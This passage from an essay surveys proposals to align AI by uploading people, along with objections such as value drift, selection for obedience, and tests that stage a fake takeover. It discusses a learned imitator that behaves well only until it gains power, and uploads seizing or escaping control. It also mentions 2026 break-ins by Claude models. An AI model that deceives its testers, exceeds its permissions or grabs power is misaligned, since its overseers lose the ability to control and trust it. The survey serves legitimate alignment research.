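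Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what might happen if emulations became cheap. An employer could save a worker's state when she was most alert, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy an hour later. Many people would refuse to work like that. But some might not see deletion as death, because another copy would carry on, and others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Shulman calls a group of emulations a *superorganism* if its members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

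This could affect how they treat everyone else. Shulman imagines a war in which either side could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might see it as routine, since it deletes and replaces its members every day and could soon replace the dead. If Maria came to think of her own deaths this way, she might find it harder to remember that other people die only once.

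### Changing her own mind

Maria could also alter the program she runs on. Shulman suggests that developers could imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery on thousands of copies, keep the few that improved and delete the rest. A ruler who heard about suffering every day would have reason to turn down her sympathy a little, since doing so would help her sleep and perhaps make clearer decisions.

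A sensible person would refuse a change that made her cruel, but might accept a series of small changes in that direction. Scott Alexander illustrates this with Gandhi, who would never take a pill that made him a murderer but might take one that made him 1% less opposed to murder in return for a large sum for charity. The altered Gandhi would then object slightly less to the next pill. If each pill removed 1% of his remaining opposition, a hundred pills would leave him with about 37% of his original opposition.

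Maria could set a limit beforehand and ask other people to enforce it. But a LessWrong discussion, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, raised the possibility that values can't easily be separated from the rest of a large mind, so an edit meant to improve her memory might also change what she cares about. The closest human experience is with psychiatric drugs, but these are much cruder, and patients usually take them under a doctor's supervision and can often stop. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes emulation as "not a stable resting point" but says it may help people build safe AI.

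### Who controls the computer

So far Maria has controlled her own hardware. If someone else owned it, they could pause her, delete her or fake everything she saw. She would not have vast power, whatever her title, and she might do much of what she did out of fear of the owner.

That control could also help people choose a trustworthy ruler. Shulman suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while examining their software directly. Testers could let one copy believe that it had taken over the world and see what it did, which would partly solve the King Lear problem. But unlike Cannell's agents, Maria has heard of computers and would probably remember agreeing to the scan, so she might behave well because she suspected a test.

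She might also treat real people as part of a simulation. People who are gentle in ordinary life kill characters in video games without hesitation, because they believe nobody gets hurt. The comparison is loose, since players have good reason to believe this. But the break-ins by Claude models in 2026 show that the belief that nobody gets hurt can be wrong.

### Selection among copies

A population of emulations could become less kind even if none of its members changed. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work. Employers mostly copy the most productive workers, so most emulations are copies of perhaps fewer than a thousand people. Any other traits those people share, including unkindness, would also become common, whether or not anyone chose them.

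Suppose that 99 emulations out of 100 would refuse an order to harm people, while one would obey any order. Employers find the obedient one a little more useful. In each round of copying, the number of refusers grows by 10% and the number of obeyers by 20%. After t rounds, the share of obeyers is:

1.2ᵗ / (1.2ᵗ + 99 × 1.1ᵗ)

| Rounds of copying | Refusers | Obeyers | Share who obey any order |
|---|---|---|---|
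| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 25 | about 1,070 | about 95 | 8% |
| 53 | about 15,500 | about 15,700 | 50% |
| 106 | about 2.4 million | about 247 million | 99% |

If a round takes a week, obeyers become the majority after about a year, even though no refuser has changed her mind and there are far more refusers than at the start. Tests comparing each emulation with its original would find nothing wrong.

Selection could work similarly among copies of one person. Maria is more compliant on some days than on others. An employer who saved her state every evening could find the day when she was too tired to argue and make a million copies from that day, each of whom really would be Maria.

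Selection can also favour kindness if the people choosing want it. Shulman hopes that carefully selecting, testing and training the earliest emulations could make them benevolent, and that groups of them could then prevent a race to copy whoever works hardest. Frequently replacing them with fresh copies from the same saved state would stop their values from drifting. He suggests that an army or police force of identical copies maintained this way could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Replacement would also preserve any mistake in the saved state, since no copy would live long enough to learn that it was wrong.

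The kind of market competition Hanson describes requires cheap emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional, and predicts that other AI systems will do most jobs better. If that is right, employers would have little reason to copy anyone. The few governments, companies and rich people who could afford emulations would choose whom to copy, and they might well prefer someone who obeyed them.

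## Plans that trust uploaded people with power

Some writers accept that an uploaded person could change for the worse but would still rather give power to one than to a machine designed from scratch. They differ in how much they would trust any single upload. The most trusting would let one upload rule alone. More cautious writers would ask uploads only to think, or would make them share power with each other.

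### An upload that cares about its original

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, imagines that someone scans his brain and runs the copy faster than he can think. The copy would be more capable than he is, but he expects it would be on his side. Both of them would want to prevent human extinction, protect the same family and friends, and find out whether P = NP, an open problem in computer science. He concludes that a mind can be much more capable than a person and still want what that person wants.

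*Weak upload sufficiency* is his claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that an emulation and its original can be almost perfectly aligned. The emulation could even act only on what the original wanted before the scan, with no special concern for its own well-being.

Wyeth is confident of the weak claim. He expects that as an emulation he would be strongly attached to his original. He also feels protective towards the person he was 10 or 15 years ago, and he has never seen a solid argument against the claim. He imagines an emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal woman gaining control of the world. If it had a comfortable virtual home and a secure computer to run on, he thinks it would remove dangers to her and try to improve her life. If it later built a successor that killed her, that would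 be a mistake, because it never wanted her dead. He allows that an emulation might plot to take its life back if its original made it work constantly for nothing, and that one running 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane.

Wyeth thinks the strong claim is roughly true of some people and false of others. Some emulations would be sentimental enough about their originals to serve them in nearly all circumstances, although torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. But an emulation would have to keep studying its original to know what she wanted. He suspects that strong sufficiency would eventually decay into weak sufficiency or something worse.

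Nobody has met their own copy, so the evidence for all this is mostly introspection. Identical twins are usually close, but they don't share memories or have competing claims to the same house. Maria and her emulation would remember buying the same tools and would love the same people. When each wanted something for herself, they would quarrel because they had the same character. Wyeth calls such wants *indexical*, meaning that they refer to a particular person, place or time. He wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving maths problems himself, and having somebody else solve them would not be enough. A copy can satisfy such a wish only for someone who counts the copy as himself.

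Even if Wyeth is right, Maria's original is the most familiar other person there could be, and would be at distance zero on the social discounting curve. If k, which sets how steeply generosity falls with distance, were 10 instead of 0.05, the emulation would still give up the full $75 for her original, but about 7 cents instead of $12.50 for the 100th person on her list. Upload sufficiency is therefore a claim about how the emulation treats her original, while her treatment of the rest of humanity depends on how steeply the curve falls.

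Wyeth says he doesn't believe in "human values" as a single thing, and he advocates aligning one system with one person. Under his plan, strangers are safe only if the uploads care about them for some other reason or if the strangers have uploads of their own. Once the technology is well tested, he wants to start with more than ten people and eventually include perhaps everyone.

### Learning a person by imitation

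The "more steps" in Wyeth's title are a substitute for a brain scanner. He would train a program to predict a person's behavior until the program amounted to an emulation of her.

One danger is that predicting Maria is harder than being Maria. Suppose she makes ten choices in a row, with ten options each time. An emulation only has to make the choices, but a program that predicts them has to assign a probability to each of ten billion possible sequences, and running an emulation a few times wouldn't be enough to estimate those probabilities. Training might therefore produce something cleverer than Maria that works out what she would do, which Yudkowsky compares to an alien actress playing a part. It would behave like Maria for as long as its task was to predict her, but, as in the King Lear problem, nobody knows what it would do once it had power.

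Wyeth accepts the argument and proposes to make the prediction easier. The trainers would give the program recordings of Maria's brain activity. If her next choice followed with certainty from the recording, predicting it would take no more work than making it, and a cleverer mind would have no advantage. With recent recordings, the program might learn only to read off choices she had already made, so the trainers would gradually supply older ones. He would also start with an untrained program, so that a failed attempt would probably not be much smarter than a human.

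A reader reported that he and his friends already get surprisingly good imitations of particular people by giving language models very long descriptions of them. Wyeth warned that such imitations are unlikely to act as the person would in new situations. Dai doubted that his own method would do much better, since getting learning systems to behave well outside their training has long been a notorious problem. Wyeth answered that both practice and theory are improving quickly. But nearly every situation that matters will be new to a program that holds vast power.

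### Thinking without ruling

An older plan requires less of the uploaded person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving an AI a way to work out its goal instead of the goal itself. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives a precise definition of such a goal. The definition uses data from a person's brain scan to pick out a model of that person, then places the model in an imaginary world with unlimited computing power. The AI's goal is whatever the imagined person eventually decides it should be.

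The AI can reason about what the person would conclude without anyone running the imaginary world, much as Maria's friends can be sure without asking her that she would not tell an AI to torture people. Christiano offered this proposal as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

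Wei Dai described a gentler version in 2018. A group of emulated people would live in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, protected from sudden changes that could distort their values and from manipulation by powerful outsiders. The AI would ultimately serve the values they settled on after reflection. Emulating them for long enough would take too much computing power, so in the meantime the AI would learn from real people. If those people became corrupt, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out what the idealised group would want.

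Maria would face few of a ruler's temptations in such a village. She would give no orders and have no flatterers or rivals to fear. If power corrupts people because they enjoy it or are rewarded for clinging to it, this arrangement would avoid most of the harm without requiring her to be unusually good. But the stakes would be the same as if she ruled, because her group's conclusion would govern everyone and nobody could overrule it. The plan relies less than a dictatorship does on the premise that people's values survive gaining power, and more on the premise that acting on those values at enormous scale is good for others.

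Comfort can also mislead people. One researcher who replied to Dai said he would often trust people living through a situation over people reasoning about it from somewhere safe. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself. Dai and Christiano answered that idealised people could choose hard experiences once they were ready. That is a good reply, although people in a pleasant village might not realise which experiences they were missing.

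In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of Christiano's plan, one reader compared the plan to kidnapping someone and keeping him in a box until he had answered a moral question. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that somebody with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating an extremely pleasant workplace and a community to work with, perhaps of emulations of herself and others. The reader still worried that small early decisions about that world could affect all the later ones, and that a person who began by creating an attractive companion might never get back to the question. Another reader thought it was far too much for one person to organise a society of emulations while stopping her own values and theirs from drifting.

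Christiano's answer also brings back the problem the plan was supposed to avoid. Someone who can create, alter and delete her own colleagues has vast power over them, so whatever such power does to people would happen to her before she chose the AI's goal. Dai's version is safer in this respect if somebody else builds and runs the village.

The person would also have good reason to think she was not in the real world, since no real computer is infinitely powerful. An agent in Cannell's simulated test might behave better if it suspected this, but the danger here is that the person's sympathies would shift. Christiano said that if he discovered he was in a hypothetical situation, his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. She might put the people she lived with ahead of billions of people outside her world whom she would never meet. Dai has pointed out that a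 selfish person might favour her idealised self over the real person it came from. Hiding the situation from her would prevent this only if she could decide how an AI should treat the world without learning that an AI would use her answer.

Other objections concern the AI. One reader worried that it might influence the imagined person to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. Another answered that she should accept no messages from it. A precise definition may also be useless in practice. If the programmers replaced the brain scan with a short scrambled code that would take an impossibly long calculation to decode, the definition would still pick out Maria, but the AI could learn nothing about her from it. A real scan would be less obscure, but the AI might still do a great deal of damage before it understood what she wanted.

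*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, also from 2012, criticises Christiano for formalising a way to hand the problem to uploads instead of solving it. It proposes that scientists work out how people make decisions, idealise that process by its own standards, and build the result into a machine. Handing over the problem still appeals to anyone who doesn't know the answer and is short of time, though. A contributor to the discussion of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* thought a huge emulation project might be worthwhile because emulated people could do years of work on moral psychology and philosophy in a short time.

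### Many uploads who check one another

If no single upload is trustworthy enough, several might restrain each other. A reader of Wyeth's post said he would not want anyone to upload a certain charming chief executive, who seemed to place no moral value on others. He also worried about people like his own distant ancestors, who had been free to worship as they liked but left to found communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. He suspected that at least one person alive would happily recreate Hell and send people there. Wyeth replied that if some uploads turned out to be evil, the rest would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

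Whether having more uploads makes a plan safer depends on what one dangerous upload can do alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that each upload independently has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If it takes a majority to do serious harm, ten uploads are very safe, because the chance that six or more are dangerous is about one in 80 million. But if any one of them could overpower the rest, adding uploads increases the risk. The chance that at least one is dangerous rises from 2% with one upload to 18% with ten and 87% with 100.

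The assumption of independence also matters, because if there is a 10% chance that this much power corrupts almost everybody, the chance of a bad majority is about 10% no matter how many uploads there are.

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, expects a single bad upload to be enough to cause disaster. He argues that uploads would not be aligned with humans or with each other, because humans aren't aligned with each other. Stalin had human values and was a disaster for the people he ruled. People of similar ability can band together against someone like him, but uploads could improve themselves at different rates. If a decent upload raised its IQ to 1,000 and one with Stalin's morals reached 10,000, Dearnaley thinks the decent one would lose. Thought police, torture and mind control would all work better in a virtual world than in this one.

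He therefore wants political rules from the start. Each person who existed as a biological human would have one vote and one set of rights. If she uploaded herself and made a million copies, she and her copies would have to share them, so Maria couldn't win elections by copying herself. Society would also ban or attach conditions to most of the advantages of being digital, such as running faster or merging with one's own copies. An upload that wanted such abilities might have to give up its mental privacy or accept changes that made it more trustworthy.

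Human police could not enforce these rules on superhuman uploads, so Dearnaley proposes a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. He concludes that uploading can't solve AI alignment, because people need to solve alignment before they can upload anyone safely.

Dearnaley rejects the possible reply that a selfish upload would be content with a virtual palace, which would take almost no resources. Davidson drew some hope from a similar thought about human dictators, but Dearnaley argues that dictators also want security, admiration, good things for their relatives and the ability to make people behave as they think right. They don't usually retire once they have a nice enough palace, partly because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. An upload with vast power would have nothing to fear from its enemies until it gave that power up.

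### Private servers and stranger minds

Another of Wyeth's readers feared that people would fill private servers with emulations and do whatever they wanted to them, undetected. A government might forbid this, but it would have little reason to keep protecting emulations in the long run, because those imprisoned on servers couldn't rise up. The possibility of an uprising is part of what keeps a democracy stable.

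Wyeth thought that nobody could predict a world of emulations in such detail. He wants to be one of the early emulations and help shape that world's culture and laws, and he expects that very many people would work on plans before uploading became practical. The reader replied that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow bigger ones than ever. Wyeth called this an isolated demand for rigour, but the reader has the better evidence. Wyeth admitted elsewhere in the discussion that people have passed laws against cruelty to animals while keeping factory farms. Surveillance might be easier among emulations, as he suggested, but that depends on who controls the servers.

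Competition could also undo a society of decent uploads. Suppose one company employs only faithful emulations while another redesigns minds from the ground up. The second company's workers can hold a million items in mind at once, where a human holds about seven, and can split into several people and rejoin. Wyeth listed several ways for the first company to win. Governments could outlaw reckless redesigns. Emulations might learn to improve themselves without losing their values, with almost no extra effort or expense, and a modest early advantage could then let companies with reasonable standards gain control of most resources over time. A small team of early emulations might also take decisive action to stop its rivals, but that team would then hold the kind of unchecked power that having many uploads was supposed to prevent.

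A reader said that his values had changed over the past ten years and that a fast copy of him would soon diverge from him. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the ways they have changed. The reader thought this mostly trivial, because the person endorsing the change already has the new values. Wyeth joked that his past self endorses his present one, since he wanted to play with swords when he was four or five and still does.

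Value drift may matter less in a society of uploads than in a single ruler, because the society only needs enough members to stay willing to stop an abuser. But if all the uploads live much faster than biological people, their concern for those people might fade at the same time. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that even one upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers, and that biological humans might then survive only on its generosity. Checks between uploads protect biological people only if enough of the uploads care what happens to them.

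Weak upload sufficiency might be most useful here. If everybody had an upload, every biological person would have somebody in the faster society who cared about them at least a little. People who refused to be copied, or who couldn't afford it, would have no such advocate. Each emulation would need an estimated 20,000 advanced chips, so at first nearly everyone would be without one.

### Galaxies and the first batch

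In the discussion of Wyeth's post, Dai feared that uploads who controlled whole stars or galaxies might do terrible things with them, or waste nearly all the good they could have done. Wyeth agreed that terrible acts were a serious danger, which good government would have to prevent. Waste worried him less. He wrote that he was "trying not to die here" and could accept losing 10% or 20% of the possible value of the future. He doubted that the loss would be even that large, because most of his own wants have diminishing returns.

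Dai answered that even a wish not to die is badly defined, since an AI that cared just enough about people to keep them in a comfortable zoo would satisfy it. He also questioned Wyeth's claim, made in support of uploading, that the only way to build a perfectly aligned successor to a person is to emulate her. If there are facts about how to turn a person's vague preferences into definite ones, her emulation might lack the ability or the interest to discover them, and a different kind of mind might serve her better. Wyeth replied that his plan didn't need every upload to work this out. Some would, and the others would have plenty of time once the danger of extinction had passed.

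He suggested choosing the first few batches of uploads for their philosophical ability. Dai thought this would be a political problem because philosophical ability goes with atheism, and many people would object to a first batch so unlike the rest of humanity. He also asked why uploads who had gained power would upload anyone else. Wyeth, who could only speak for himself, said that if he were in the first batch, he would try to upload a lot of rationalists (members of the community around LessWrong) and would not try to rule alone.

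That answer reflects well on him, but a society of like-minded people might not check itself well. Its members would quickly notice if one of them turned cruel, but they would be slow to notice a mistake they all shared. Dai would prefer to pause AI development for decades while people learned how to do philosophy reliably. He considered carefully chosen uploads somewhat acceptable but a lot scarier than a pause, partly because power corrupts. Wyeth doubted that a long pause was possible, because computing power keeps getting cheaper, which would make a ban harder to enforce over time.

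In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes raises a more general reservation, that emulations would keep some, but not all, of the problems he sees in machines with human-like drives. He mentions imbalances of power and the distribution shifts that new technology brings. Having many uploads of similar ability would partly address the power imbalances, since the uploads could catch and shame each other. It would do little about the distribution shifts, because an invention that made human instincts misfire would affect all of them.

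### Costs of getting there

Even someone who would trust a finished emulation might oppose the research needed to build one. Researchers would probably learn how parts of the brain produce intelligence before they could emulate a whole person, and AI companies could copy those parts into machines that had no human kindness. On this argument, solving all the problems of emulation would be excellent, but a project is much more likely to solve between 5% and 95% of them, which would be harmful.

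Secrecy would help only if a very large project could go on for years without a leak. Researchers could also emulate just the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes involved in learning. The result might resemble a person for a minute or so, which would make it fairly safe but not very useful. The argument would be weaker if AI companies had already discovered the brain's main algorithms themselves, because an emulation project would then reveal little new.

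Using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model raises the risk that the finished system will be capable but not very human, because it is easier to find something that works than to find what the human brain does. This objection applies especially to Wyeth's method, which relies on machine learning throughout.

Byrnes would like scientists to develop brain scanning before anyone builds a brain-like AGI. If the AGI came first, its builders might have only months to invent a scanner before a rival built something dangerous. They might need an AGI to design tiny robots that could enter a living brain and record trillions of connections, and he thinks even a superintelligence would be unlikely to succeed at that.

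The uploads themselves could also suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company building an emulation called Emma in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as an incoherent average of them. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind is like that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and she needs about another million years of trial and error to think clearly. Her makers keep her confined, watch her and change her goals to make her safe. Most people would consider it monstrous for a company to treat a human this way.

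Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning minds like Emma's, though they don't claim it would be impossible to do so ethically. Nearly every safeguard for choosing a trustworthy upload risks mistreating the upload. Staging a false takeover deceives her, and replacing her with a fresh copy may kill her. Maria could agree to all of this before the scan, but her copy might feel differently once it was the one confined. Emma could not have agreed beforehand because she didn't exist yet.

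Mistreatment is also a safety problem. Wyeth thinks an emulation might turn against its original if the original exploited it, and it would have even less reason to spare a company that had deceived and confined it. But kinder treatment would mean fewer tests and less control, so the developers would know less about the person they were about to give power to.

### What each plan assumes about people

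| Plan | Power an upload would have | What must be true of human values |
|---|---|---|
| One upload rules (the extreme case Wyeth considers) | All of it | Her affection for her original survives copying and power, and she also cares enough about strangers |
| Idealised people choose an AI's goal (Christiano, Dai) | None day to day, but the final say over what the AI wants | Reflection in comfort leads somewhere good for everyone, and the people reflecting still care about a world they have left |
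| Many uploads check each other (Wyeth) | A share, roughly equal to the others' | Most uploads stay decent enough to stop the rest, and some of them care about people who have no upload |
| Uploads live under an aligned AI's laws (Dearnaley) | Limited, under supervision | Very little, because the AI restrains even bad uploads |

Under a single ruler, everything depends on one person's character, including how much less she cares about people distant from her. The idealised thinkers need less resistance to temptation but better judgement, because they must say what a good future would be. A society of uploads can tolerate some bad members and a good deal of disagreement, but its members must stay roughly equal in power, which good values alone can't guarantee.

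Dearnaley's plan requires the least of uploaded people, but it can't begin until someone has built an AI more trustworthy than any human. Anyone who had such an AI would have much less reason to give uploads power.
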